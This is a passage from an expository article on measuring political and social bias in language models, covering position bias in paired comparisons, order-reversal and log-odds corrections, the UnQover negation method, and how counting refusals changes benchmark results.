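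The size of the effect varies widely across models. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues swapped two of the three answer options in BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups, between 0.0% and 72.6% of a model's choices changed. For most models designed to return a probability for each option, fewer than 10% changed. The highest rates came from general models that had to reply with a letter, which is closer to how a chatbot answers the political test.

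Models also differ in which slot they favour. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which had models compare summaries of texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders only once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced, picking the second in both orders 68 times and the first 38 times. In *PerSo* (2026), 12 of the 15 models chose the first of two persuaders between 45% and 58% of the time, while the other three favoured the second. An even split does not rule out position bias. A model that always picks the first slot on half of the pairs and the second slot on the rest will choose each slot 50% of the time, yet its chosen sentence will change on every pair when the order is swapped.

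Even a single model's position bias can vary between tasks. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. In one task, JEV compared two survey respondents' explanations of interest rates and chose the more knowledgeable respondent. In the other, it chose which of two answers about the US debt ceiling expressed more uncertainty. Swapping the order changed its choice on 8.8% of pairs in the first task and 8.5% in the second. It favoured the second slot by about 3.6 percentage points when judging knowledge, but had almost no overall lean when judging uncertainty (0.3 points towards the first slot).

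Randomness explains few of these flips, because JEV chose the same winner 98.6% of the time when Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated 493 identical requests. Scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.982, so the flips had little effect on the overall ranking of the interest-rate answers.

Position bias can do much more damage in a political questionnaire. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the scoring of the Political Compass Test, whose economic and social scales run from −10 to +10. They calculated that a model that ignored the statements and always chose the first option, "Strongly Disagree", would score 0.0 on the economic scale and +4.36 on the social one, which is strongly authoritarian. The economic answers cancel out because agreement counts as left-wing on nine items and right-wing on nine, but the social items are split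 31 to 12, which leaves a net score.

Position bias has no settled explanation. A model may give more weight to the last option because it is the most recent text in the prompt. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models that reason before answering consistently favoured the last option, and suggests that they may treat earlier text as steps in an argument and the last option as its conclusion. Inserting the phrase "let me think about it" between the options moved judgments towards the later one, which supports this idea. The models were less affected on factual questions than on questions of human preference. Neither explanation accounts for models that favour the first option, or for JEV's different behaviour on two similar tasks.

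### Why weak preferences are most affected

A simple calculation based on *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) shows why position matters most when a model barely prefers one sentence. Suppose that each sentence gets a score that varies randomly around an average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model picks the higher score. The Democratic sentence has an average advantage of $\delta$, and the favoured slot adds $\beta$ to whichever sentence is in it. The probabilities of choosing the Democratic sentence are then

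$$P(\text{favoured slot}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta + \beta}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P(\text{other slot}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta - \beta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let the slot be worth 1 point. If neither sentence has an advantage, the Democratic one wins 76% of the time in the favoured slot and 24% in the other. With an advantage of 3, it wins 99.8% and 92% of the time. The pull of the slot is equally strong in both cases, but the expected flip rate falls from 64% to 8%.

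JEV's answers about interest rates fit this pattern closely. Denney and DiGiuseppe grouped 27,367 pairs by the probability that JEV gave to its chosen answer:

| Probability of the chosen answer | Pairs | Share that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 5,537 | 36.55% |
| 50–70% | 2,984 | 11.46% |
| 70–85% | 2,881 | 1.39% |
| 85–95% | 3,862 | 0.03% |
| Above 95% | 12,103 | 0.00% |

JEV could also answer that the two sentences were equally plausible, so its chosen answer could have a probability below 50%. Pairs where this happened made up a fifth of the total but had about 84% of the flips. The nearly 16,000 pairs where JEV was at least 85% sure had about one flip.

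Models can show position bias even when the two options are identical. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered 12 models pairs of investment portfolios, including 170 pairs in which both portfolios were the same. A model with no position bias would split its choices between these evenly. GPT-4o, one of the models in Kumar and colleagues' political benchmark, chose the portfolio in the same position about 99.5% of the time, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were even more lopsided. Replacing "A" and "B" with random labels made no meaningful difference. However, when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it after Buchanan and Foster corrected for order.

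A political test contains some pairs where the model has a strong association and others where it has none. For example, a model may strongly associate Nixon with "political scandals" but associate neither party with "ineffective governance structures". The order of the sentences could then determine its answer to the second pair without affecting its answer to the first. Kumar and colleagues did not report results by order, so we can't tell from their totals which topics were affected.

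### What a flip means

If a model picks a different sentence when the order is reversed, it may have no real preference and be choosing by position. It may also have a preference that position overrides in one of the two orders. The researcher should record a tie in the first case, but doing so in the second would hide the association the test is meant to find.

Some evidence supports the first interpretation. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), six models compared pairs of responses under instructions that did not specify which should win if the criteria conflicted. In 518 pairs, equal numbers of criteria favoured each response, and no model chose the same response in both orders. Two models always declined to choose, while the other four occasionally chose and always picked the response displayed as "A". When more criteria favoured one response, the models sometimes chose the same response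 in both orders, and in all 577 of these cases they chose the one that more criteria favoured.

But a model may also change its choice when the order is reversed even if it has a good reason to prefer one option. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between an original research proposal and a version with a planted flaw, and some picked the original in only one of the two orders. In those cases, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw when explaining its correct choice 92.0% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 75.7% of the time. Scoring these pairs as ties would therefore understate what the models knew.

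Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, studied this problem using policy questions on which people in the same political camp often disagree, such as nuclear power and the legal status of sex work. The models answered on a five-point scale between two opposing stances, with indifference at the midpoint, and saw the stances in both orders. A model is consistent if it supports the same stance in both orders, indifferent if it chooses the midpoint, and inconsistent if its support moves to the other stance when the order changes. With only two options, indifference would be hard to distinguish from inconsistency.

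Nikolaev found that models often gave inconsistent answers but surprisingly seldom chose the neutral midpoint. When they did take a stance, their answers were remarkably similar. If every inconsistent answer came from indifference, the models should have used the midpoint more often. They may have been indifferent without reporting it, perhaps because their training rewards definite answers, or they may have had weak preferences that the order of the sentences could reverse.

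An option such as "no difference" therefore helps, but it can still hide a preference. JEV chose "unknown" on 99.5% of the BBQ questions that lacked enough information to answer, yet Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that the remaining probability leaned towards the stereotyped answer.

Answer probabilities are more informative, provided the researcher has them for both orders. If a model gives the Democratic sentence a 99% chance in the first slot and 1% in the second, the slot fully explains the result. If the figures are 99% and 40%, the most likely choice still flips, but the model probably has some preference for the Democrats. A high probability in one order is little evidence of a preference, since GPT-4o made near-certain choices even between identical portfolios.

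Such probabilities are not always available or useful. Anthropic does not provide them, and OpenAI provides none when its GPT-6 Luna model reasons before answering. Without reasoning, Luna gave probabilities below 1% or above 99% in 74% of comparisons between European parties, compared with 18% for JEV. A model's self-reported confidence is no substitute, since Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence on every item in *Tampered ML*.

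When a developer withholds a model's answer probabilities, researchers can estimate them by presenting the sentences many times in each order and counting the answers. If the model picks the first sentence in all 20 runs of each order, position is determining its answer. If its choices vary within each order, a different answer after a single swap may be random. Very small differences in probability would take many runs to detect.

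Two kinds of control pair would make the results easier to interpret. Showing a model the same sentence twice measures its position bias when no preference is possible. A pair with a clear factual answer, such as whether Nixon or Kennedy resigned as president, tests whether strong evidence overcomes that bias. If the model changes its answer to the resignation question when the order is swapped, position bias may well be hiding real associations on other topics where its answer also changes. If it answers that question correctly in both orders but changes its answer on "ineffective governance structures", indifference is the more likely explanation.

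## Reversing the order of the entities

A single answer reflects both a model's preference for an entity and its preference for a position. If the two preferences add together, a researcher can separate them by asking about the same pair in both orders and comparing the results.

### Separating the entity from the slot

Call the entities D and R, for a Democrat and a Republican. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the model chooses D when D comes first and second. Suppose that only two things move the model away from an even split. One is an entity effect $e$, which favours D in both orders. The other is a slot effect $s$, which favours whichever entity comes first. Then

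$$p_1 = \tfrac{1}{2} + e + s, \qquad p_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + e - s$$

Adding the two equations removes $s$, and subtracting them removes $e$:

$$e = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}, \qquad s = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2}$$

A model that always picks D has $e = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $s = 0$, while one that always picks the first sentence has $e = 0$ and $s = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The slot effect $s$ is half of the position bias defined earlier, because a swap both moves D out of the favoured slot and moves R into it.

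A large entity effect limits the size of the slot effect, because no probability can exceed 1. In the benchmark's American results, for example, Democrats received 93% of the positive associations. If Kumar and colleagues put Democrats first in half of the positive prompts, the average of $p_1$ and $p_2$ was about 0.93. Since $p_1$ was at most 1, $p_2$ was at least about 0.86, and the slot effect was at most about 0.07. No such limit applies to a party that received half of the choices, because a model that always picked the first slot would give the same result.

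The simple equations fail near the extremes, because a model that already chooses D 95% of the time cannot gain another 10 points when D moves to a better slot. Denney and DiGiuseppe found that JEV's pull towards the second slot was about 11 percentage points on the pairs where it was least sure of its answer, but 0.05 points where it was more than 95% sure.

Researchers therefore often add the effects on the scale of log odds, where a constant push changes a probability near 50% a lot and one near 100% very little. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give every item a score $\theta$ and every model a single slot term $b$. For D and R, this means

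$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = \theta_D - \theta_R + b, \qquad \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} = \theta_D - \theta_R - b$$

The average of the two log odds is the preference for D over R that Song and colleagues calculated, and half the difference between the two log odds is the slot term. The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank items from paired comparisons.

### One hundred pairs in both orders

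Suppose a researcher asks a model about 100 pairs on positive topics, each in both orders, and gets these answers:

| Model's choices | Pairs | Choice when D is first | Choice when D is second |
|---|---|---|---|
| D both times | 40 | D | D |
| R both times | 10 | R | R |
| First slot both times | 45 | D | R |
| Second slot both times | 5 | R | D |

Four different percentages for D follow from the same answers:

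| Calculation | D's share | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| D always first: (40 + 45) / 100 | 85% | Answers to people who name D first |
| D always second: (40 + 5) / 100 | 45% | Answers to people who name R first |
| Average of both orders | 65% | Answers when either order is equally likely |
| Consistent pairs only: 40 / (40 + 10) | 80% | The balance among pairs on which the order made no difference |

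An experimenter who always put D first would report a strong preference for D, and one who always put D second would report a slight preference for R. Using both orders gives an entity effect of 0.15 and a slot effect of 0.20. The slot effect matches the model's overall choices, since it chose the first slot in 140 of its 200 answers, or 70%, which is 20 points above an even split.

On the log-odds scale, the shares of 85% and 45% become 1.73 and −0.20. Their average is 0.77, which converts back to a 68% preference for D. This is slightly above the 65% from averaging the percentages directly.

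The 80% is the easiest figure to misread because it leaves out half of the pairs. A model with four consistent choices of D and one of R would also have a share of 80%. A researcher who reports this share should therefore also report the flip rate, which is 50% here.

A consistent answer doesn't prove a firm preference either. Suppose the model treats all 100 pairs alike and chooses D at random, with an 85% chance when D is first and a 45% chance when D is second. On average, it would pick D both times on about 38 pairs, R both times on 8, the first slot both times on 47 and the second on 7. These numbers are very close to those in the example, so the same results could come from a model with firm preferences on half of the pairs or from one with the same loose preference on all of them. Running each pair several times in each order would distinguish the two.

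Keeping only the consistent pairs also exaggerates weak preferences. A model with no slot effect that picks D 60% of the time will pick D twice on 36% of pairs and R twice on 16%, so D's share of the consistent pairs is 69%.

### Testing 40 against 10

The consistent pairs are still useful for testing whether the model prefers either entity. If it has no preference, then $e = 0$, and the probability of choosing D both times is $(\tfrac{1}{2}+s)(\tfrac{1}{2}-s) = \tfrac{1}{4} - s^2$. The probability of choosing R both times is the same, however strong the slot effect. In each of the other 50 pairs, the model chose D once and R once, so those pairs do not favour either.

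A sign test asks how often 50 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 10:

$$2 \times \sum_{k=40}^{50} \binom{50}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{50} \approx 0.00002$$

This is strong evidence of a preference for D only if the pairs are independent, which the benchmark's pooled choices are not. Suppose the 50 consistent pairs cover five topics, with ten pairs each, and the model always makes the same choice within a topic. The result is then four topics against one, and five fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time.

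Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, measured how ignoring this kind of dependence affects confidence intervals. They simulated models that judged pairs of responses, with judgments of the same prompt tending to agree. The 95% confidence intervals that treated every judgment as independent contained the true value only 83% to 84% of the time. Grouping the judgments by prompt raised this to about 95%. In a political test, a researcher could group the answers by topic, and separately by politician, to see whether the result still holds.

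### Complete and incomplete designs

Full reversal needs two prompts for every pair, so researchers may prefer a cheaper design. The main options differ in how much of the slot effect they remove:

| Design | Prompts per 100 pairs | Slot effect in the overall result | Effect of order on a single pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| D first in every pair | 100 | Remains in full | Unknown |
| Random order for each pair | 100 | Cancels on average, apart from chance imbalance | Unknown |
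| Every pair in both orders | 200 | Cancels | Can be measured |
| Three runs per pair, with the order varied | 300 | Cancels only if the imbalances offset each other | Mixed with random variation |

If D comes first in a fraction $f$ of the prompts, and the effects are the same for every pair, D's expected share is

$$f p_1 + (1-f) p_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + e + (2f - 1)s$$

The last term is zero only when $f$ is one half. If D is in the first slot 60% of the time, a fifth of the slot effect remains, and D's share in the worked example would rise from 65% to 69%. A model that always picks the first slot would then choose D 60% of the time despite having no preference between the entities.

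This could easily look like partisanship. If D comes first in 60% of the positive prompts and 40% of the negative ones, the model would give D 60% of the praise and only 40% of the blame. With 1,000 positive prompts, a 95% confidence interval for D's share of the praise would run from about 57% to 63%, which appears to rule out an even split. A larger test would narrow the interval but still center it near 60% rather than 50%.

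Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, found this kind of imbalance in MT-Bench, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compared chatbots' answers. The chatbot claude-v1 appeared second much more often than first, while llama-13b appeared first more often than second. Katoch and colleagues point out that adding more comparisons arranged in the same way would not remove the resulting error.

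Random assignment prevents a systematic imbalance, but small tests can still end up uneven by chance. With 100 pairs, a split of 60/40 or worse occurs about 6% of the time. With ten pairs, it occurs about 75% of the time. Each of Kumar and colleagues' datasets has ten positive prompts that compare Democrats and Republicans by name. A researcher can avoid this imbalance by assigning exactly half of the pairs to each order within each polarity, and ideally within each topic and each pair of names. If only the total is balanced, D could still come first in every positive prompt and second in every negative one.

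#### Estimating the slot effect from one order

A design with one order per pair can sometimes reveal the slot effect if it includes several entities. Cai and colleagues show that this depends on whether the comparisons form a suitable loop. For example, a prompt could put the BJP before Congress, another Congress before the Communist Party, and a third the Communist Party before the BJP. Adding up the log odds of choosing the first party in each prompt gives

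$$(\theta_B - \theta_C + b) + (\theta_C - \theta_M + b) + (\theta_M - \theta_B + b) = 3b$$

The parties' scores cancel, leaving three times the slot term. The researcher needs answer probabilities or many repeated runs to estimate the log odds. The method also assumes that the slot term is the same for all three pairs and that one score per party explains the model's choices.

The Democratic and Republican parties form only one pair, so they cannot form a loop. The six American presidents can, for example with Obama against Trump, Trump against Biden, Biden against Bush and Bush against Obama. But if the Democrat always comes first, the slot term cancels along with the scores, and the researcher cannot tell a preference for Democrats from a preference for the first slot. To separate the two, the researcher has to put the Republican first in at least some pairs.

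*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) takes a similar shortcut. It notes that averaging both orders requires two model calls per comparison, and proposes estimating a single parameter for position bias from how often the model favours the first position overall. In tests for political bias, this works only if the party the model favours doesn't also appear first more often.

#### Why three runs are not enough

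If Kumar and colleagues counterbalanced the order by changing it between their three runs, no pair could have been balanced, because one entity would have come first in at least two of the runs.

Taking the most common of the three answers makes this worse. Suppose D comes first in two of the prompts and R comes first in the other. A model that always picks the first slot answers D twice and R once, so the majority rule records D, the same result as if the model had chosen D all three times. Requiring three matching answers would exclude this model's choices, but it would also exclude a model with a real but weaker preference that sometimes changes its answer at random.

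An even number of runs avoids the problem. Asking each pair once in each order would have required 880 calls per model and dataset, compared with the 1,320 that Kumar and colleagues made. Asking twice in each order would have required 1,760 calls, but would also have shown how often the model changed its answer to the same prompt.

### What averaging cannot fix

Full reversal removes the advantage that a constant slot effect gives to one side, but averaging the two probabilities still understates the strength of the preference. Cai and colleagues prove that, in their logistic model, any slot effect moves the average closer to 50% but never reverses the preference. This is why the average in the worked example was 65% and the log-odds estimate was 68%.

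The loss can be much larger. The following table applies their formula to a model that would choose D 60% or 90% of the time if position had no influence:

| Chance of picking the first of two equally plausible sentences | Average share for D if the true preference is 60% | Average share for D if the true preference is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no slot effect) | 60% | 90% |
| 75% | 57.6% | 85.7% |
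| 90% | 53.7% | 74.4% |
| 99% | 50.4% | 54.1% |

With the strongest slot effect in the table, even a 90% preference looks almost neutral. Counting only consistent pairs does not help much. If the true preference is 60%, the model would answer consistently on only about 2% of pairs, so a researcher would need more than 2,000 pairs to find 50 consistent ones. A balanced result therefore shows that a model has no preference only if its slot effect is also small.

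Liu and colleagues found this weakening in real models that judged other models' responses. They averaged each judge's choices over both orders, then measured its sensitivity, or how strongly its choices responded to differences in quality. Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity was only 54% of the estimate from a method that modelled position directly. The median across 15 judges was 93%, so most judges lost little sensitivity. But modelling position can't always recover a preference. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first response in more than 99% of judgments when shown the same responses in both orders, and its estimated sensitivity was zero even with position modelled.

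An unbalanced order can also hide a preference. In one of Liu and colleagues' calculations, the better response came first in only 40% of comparisons, and the judge moderately preferred the first slot. Ignoring position gave an estimate of 0.528 for the judge's sensitivity, when the true value was 1.

Averaging can also mislead when the slot effect depends on the entity. Suppose a model would choose D and R equally often if order had no effect. Putting D first raises D's chance of being chosen by 30 percentage points, but putting R first raises R's chance by only 10. The model then chooses D 80% of the time when D is first and 40% when D is second, for an average of 60%. The equations give an entity effect of 0.10 and a slot effect of 0.20, even though D's whole advantage comes from the first slot helping D more than R.

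Reversing the order cannot distinguish this model from one with an ordinary preference for D and the same slot effect on both entities, since both models have $p_1 = 0.8$ and $p_2 = 0.4$. The distinction may not matter to someone who wants to know how a model answers users' questions, because both models favour D on average. It matters to a researcher who treats the 60% as an association stored in the model, independent of how the question is asked.

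### UnQover and negated questions

Reversing the order also does not remove a model's general preference for a name. A model may choose "Obama" over "Nixon" in both orders because it tends to choose Obama, whatever the topic. Li, Khot and colleagues (2020), in *UNQOVERing Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions*, addressed this by also asking each question in a negated form. Their method, UnQover, tests models with passages that do not contain the answer. For example, one passage states that Gerald lives in the same city as Jennifer, and the question is who was a hunter.

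The model gives each name a score between 0 and 1, based on the probability of that name as the answer. Let $S(x_1 \mid \tau_{12}, a)$ be the score for person $x_1$ when $x_1$ comes first in the passage and the question concerns attribute $a$, such as being a hunter. Let $\tau_{21}$ be the passage with the names reversed and $\bar{a}$ the negated attribute. The bias towards $x_1$ is the average score in the original question minus the average score in the negated one:

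$$B(x_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(x_1 \mid \tau_{12}, a) + S(x_1 \mid \tau_{21}, a)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(x_1 \mid \tau_{12}, \bar{a}) + S(x_1 \mid \tau_{21}, \bar{a})\big]$$

The comparison between the two people is then

$$C(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[B(x_1) - B(x_2)\big]$$

A positive result means that the model associates the attribute more with $x_1$. Li and colleagues give the following scores from a version of the language model RoBERTa trained to answer questions:

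| First name in the passage | Question | Gerald | Jennifer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerald | Who was a hunter? | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Jennifer | Who was a hunter? | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Gerald | Who can never be a hunter? | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Jennifer | Who can never be a hunter? | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The model's answer to the original question flips with the order. Averaging the two orders gives Gerald 0.40 and Jennifer 0.59, so reversal alone would suggest that the model sees Jennifer as the likelier hunter. But it also prefers Jennifer as the person who can never be a hunter, and by a wider margin, 0.74 to 0.235. Much of her advantage evidently has nothing to do with hunting. The bias scores subtract it:

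$$B(\text{Gerald}) = 0.40 - 0.235 = 0.165, \qquad B(\text{Jennifer}) = 0.59 - 0.74 = -0.15$$

$$C(\text{Gerald}, \text{Jennifer}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.165 - (-0.15)\big] \approx 0.16$$

Li and colleagues give the final score as 0.31, but this is the difference between their rounded bias scores before dividing by two. The error does not change the conclusion that, after both corrections, the model associates hunting more with Gerald.

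By construction, the final score stays the same if the names swap places in the passage. It changes sign if the question is negated, because the original and negated terms trade places. Any fixed bonus for one name appears in both questions and cancels. Li and colleagues rightly claim this only for first-order effects. If a model favours a name more strongly in ordinary questions than in negated ones, some of that preference will remain after the subtraction. One of their models, a small version of BERT, had a slight bias towards male names even for the occupations it linked most closely with women, which a fixed bonus for male names could not have produced.

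The method also relies on the model understanding negation. If a model ignores the word "never" and gives the same scores to both questions, every bias score is zero, even if the model strongly associates hunters with men. Li and colleagues found that models recognized "never" and antonyms much better than simpler negations such as "isn't", but negation remained a serious problem. A name's score in the original question should match the other name's score in the negated one, but the average difference ranged from 0.25 to 0.63 across the 15 models tested on gender and occupation. Reversing the order of the names changed a score by an average of 0.15 to 0.57. These were small models from 2020 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current chatbots handle negation.

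A political test could use the same design by asking which sentence makes more sense and then which makes less sense, presenting the sentences in both orders each time. A model that chooses the same party all four times is responding to the name. Kumar and colleagues' positive and negative topics are a looser check because most of them are not exact opposites. A model could reasonably associate the same president with both "administrative prowess" and "policy blunders", whereas picking the same sentence as both more and less plausible is a contradiction.

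## Refusals and what they show

The calculations so far all require the model to choose between two entities, but it may reply without choosing. How a researcher classifies such replies can change both the refusal rate and the model's apparent political preference.

### Kinds of non-answer

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions that compare a Democrat (D) with a Republican (R). The model chooses D 45 times and R 25 times. The other 30 replies might break down as follows:

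| Reply | Number | Example | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 8 | "I can't compare politicians in this way." | Training to avoid the subject |
| "Both" | 10 | "The two sentences are equally plausible." | No preference, or reluctance to state one |
| "Neither" | 6 | "Neither sentence makes sense." | Both claims seem implausible |
| Rejects the premise | 4 | "No president has ended caste divisions." | The topic conflicts with what the model has learned |
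| Unreadable | 2 | A reply that breaks off too early | A technical or formatting fault |

Counting only replies in which the model declines to answer would give a refusal rate of 8%. Nawale and colleagues also count "both" and "neither", which would raise the rate to 24%. Counting every reply that doesn't pick one of the two sentences gives 30%.

The preference for D changes too, though less. D has 45 of the 70 choices, or 64%. Splitting each "both" answer evenly between the two politicians lowers this to 62.5%, and splitting all 30 non-answers lowers it to 60%.

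Some replies come close to choosing a sentence without giving its number. If the topic is "multiple legal indictments", for example, the reply "No prosecutor ever indicted Kennedy" rejects only one of the two sentences. A program that looks for a "1" or a "2" would classify it as unreadable.

A broad definition of refusal can greatly increase the measured refusal rate. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had simulated users reveal randomly assigned political views to six AI systems and then ask about subjects such as abortion. Timoneda counted a reply as a refusal if it set out both sides without endorsing either, but counted "I think both sides have real merit" as a position because the system presented it as its own view. By this rule, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 92% of the time on abortion, while GPT-5.5 refused 7% of the time. Timoneda notes that similar audits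 record a refusal only when a model explicitly declines, which is rare. Those audits might have classed many of Claude's replies as neutral answers.

### Refusals in INDIC-BIAS

Nawale and colleagues built INDIC-BIAS, the benchmark behind the political plausibility question, around 85 Indian identity groups: 24 castes, 12 religious groups, 30 regional groups and 19 tribes. Annotators and five sociologists drew up more than 1,800 topics. GPT-4o then wrote scenarios on these topics, using 50 human-written examples for each task, and annotators checked the results. The final benchmark has about 20,000 scenario templates.

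The plausibility task pairs two versions of the same scenario, and each ordinary topic has a positive and a negative scenario. For chain snatching, a common street crime, a member of the group either stops a thief or has been arrested as one. The researchers compared every possible pair of groups within a category, so the 24 castes alone gave 276 pairs. They also wrote scenarios about specific stereotypes, pairing each stereotype's target group with ten randomly chosen groups it does not target.

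A separate judgment task puts both groups into one ambiguous story. For example, a purse goes missing at a bus terminal where people from two communities were present, and the model has to pick who would get the blame. The table gives the percentage of caste questions that each of the 14 models refused, counting "both" and "neither" as refusals:

| Model | Plausibility, positive | Plausibility, negative | Plausibility, stereotype | Judgment, positive | Judgment, negative |
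|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.2 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3B | 0 | 0.2 | 12.2 | 69.3 | 70.1 |
| Llama 8B | 0 | 0.2 | 12.8 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Llama 70B | 0 | 0.9 | 21.0 | 58.3 | 53.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 16.9 | 59.6 | 12.1 | 58.9 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.6 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 87.7 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 27B | 3.2 | 21.0 | 29.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.4 | 86.0 | 83.8 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Mistral 22B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.6 | 10.7 |
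| Mixtral 8×7B | 59.4 | 62.3 | 43.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.8 | 0.6 | 21.0 | 32.1 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70.5 | 90.0 | 52.3 | 42.4 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.8 | 6.4 | 14.6 | 77.5 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.2 | 7.7 | 26.5 | 89.9 | 83.4 |

Most models rarely refused the ordinary plausibility questions, and those that did refuse usually refused more of the negative questions than the positive ones. Changing the task had a much larger effect. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 2.2% of the positive caste questions in the plausibility task and 89.9% in the judgment task, although both tasks covered the same castes. GPT-4o's rate fell from 70.5% to 42.4%. A model's refusal rate on one task is therefore weak evidence of how cautious it is in general.

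When models did choose, their choices often followed familiar prejudices. Asked which of two negative scenarios about crime was more plausible, they picked the one about Dalits, whom the caste system long treated as untouchable, in nearly 70% of comparisons. They picked the one about Brahmins, the traditional priestly caste, in less than 35%.

Nawale and colleagues also tried changing the prompt for four models. Adding the option "None of the above" raised refusal rates in all of them, though slightly less for Llama 3.3 70B. Evidently, the models would have picked neither scenario in some of the original cases if the prompt had allowed it. Asking models to reason before answering had no consistent effect. Gemma 27B refused considerably more often, the Llama models did not, and Mixtral refused slightly less often.

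Counting refusals as answers also affects the benchmark's stereotype score, the share of stereotype scenarios in which a model picks the targeted group. Nawale and colleagues put the chance level at 33.3% because they count refusal as a third possible answer. But a model that never refuses and picks at random would score 50%, so it could look prejudiced. A model that refuses 90% of the time cannot score above 10%, even if it picks the targeted group whenever it answers.

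### Why GPT-4o answered every political question

GPT-4o refused 90% of the negative caste comparisons, but it had a bias rate of 100% on both of Kumar and colleagues' datasets, which means it never refused in 2,640 answers. The published results rule out some of the possible explanations.

Different counting rules are not enough to explain the difference in refusals. Many of GPT-4o's refusals on caste may have been replies of "both", but it did not reply that way to the positive questions about American presidents. If the pooled totals count choices between presidents, as seems likely, GPT-4o named a president in response to every one of those questions. Asking each question three times should also have made refusals easier to catch, since a model that refused 70% of the time would refuse at least once in three runs on 97% of prompts.

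Another possibility is that politicians have public records, whereas the model has nothing to judge an unnamed pickpocket by. This may explain some answers on the ordinary topics in NeutQA, but it cannot explain those in AdverQA, where GPT-4o picked which president was more likely to have orchestrated the murder of voters despite a lack of evidence.

INDIC-BIAS provides some support for greater sensitivity about caste and religion than about region. GPT-4o refused 47.9% of positive comparisons between regional groups, 70.5% between castes and 73.5% between religions. Even the lowest rate is far from zero, so any difference in sensitivity would have to be large.

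The difference in refusals between the two studies could be due to sensitivity, the instructions or the model version. GPT-4o's refusals on positive caste questions fell by 28 percentage points between INDIC-BIAS's two tasks, and a stronger instruction to answer might lower them further. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times, so the two studies may not have tested the same version.

### Refusals on positive and negative topics

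Kumar and colleagues don't list refusals by polarity for each model, but a short calculation recovers them. They report each model's bias rate and the share of its answered prompts that were positive. For GPT-4.1 on AdverQA's 440 prompts, the number of positive prompts without a refusal was

$$440 \times 0.916 \times 0.541 \approx 218$$

GPT-4.1 therefore refused at least once on 2 of the 220 positive prompts. The same calculation gives 185 negative prompts without a refusal, which leaves 35 with one. For the other models, the results also come out very close to whole numbers:

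| Model and dataset | Positive prompts with a refusal | Negative prompts with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, AdverQA | 2 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet, AdverQA | 0 | 28 |
| Claude Opus, AdverQA | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet, NeutQA | 2 | 30 |
| All other combinations | 0 | 0 |

Of the 100 cases in which a model refused a prompt at least once, 96 involved a negative topic. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet had the most refusals. GPT-4.1 refused only AdverQA prompts, so how extreme the accusations were probably mattered, but Claude Sonnet refused about as many ordinary accusations as extreme ones.

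A prompt counts as refused if the model refuses it at least once in three runs, so the 35 negative prompts GPT-4.1 refused could mean 35 to 105 refusals in 660 answers, or 5% to 16%. The paper's text gives AdverQA bias rates of 95.0% for positive prompts and 92.6% for negative ones, while its table implies 99.8% and 95.0%. Both versions show more refusals on negative topics.

Kumar and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet as having a slight positive skew, because 53% to 54% of their associations were positive. The refusals fully account for this skew, since a model that declines to make some accusations ends up with more praise than blame overall, whichever party it prefers.

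Such refusals can also distort a single party's skew, which is the ratio of its positive associations to its negative ones. A model that refused half of the negative prompts at random would halve both parties' negative associations and double both ratios, with no change in its preference between the parties.

### Which name the model avoids

When a model refuses to compare two names, the refusal doesn't show which name caused it. If a model declines to say whether Obama or Trump is more likely to have a record of "rampant corruption", it may be avoiding an accusation against Obama, an accusation against Trump, or any comparison of politicians. Varying the pairs helps a little. If the model refuses whenever Obama appears but answers when Trump is paired with Kennedy or Biden, Obama's name is probably involved. It still isn't clear whether the model would have accused Obama or the other politician.

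Asking about one politician at a time is more direct. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, asked 18 models about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump on 45 subjects. Separate questions asked what each candidate's policies were, what positive effects they had and what negative effects they had. With ten repetitions, this produced 48,600 replies. The average refusal rates were:

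| Question about the candidate's policies | Biden | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| What they are | 2.1% | 3.9% |
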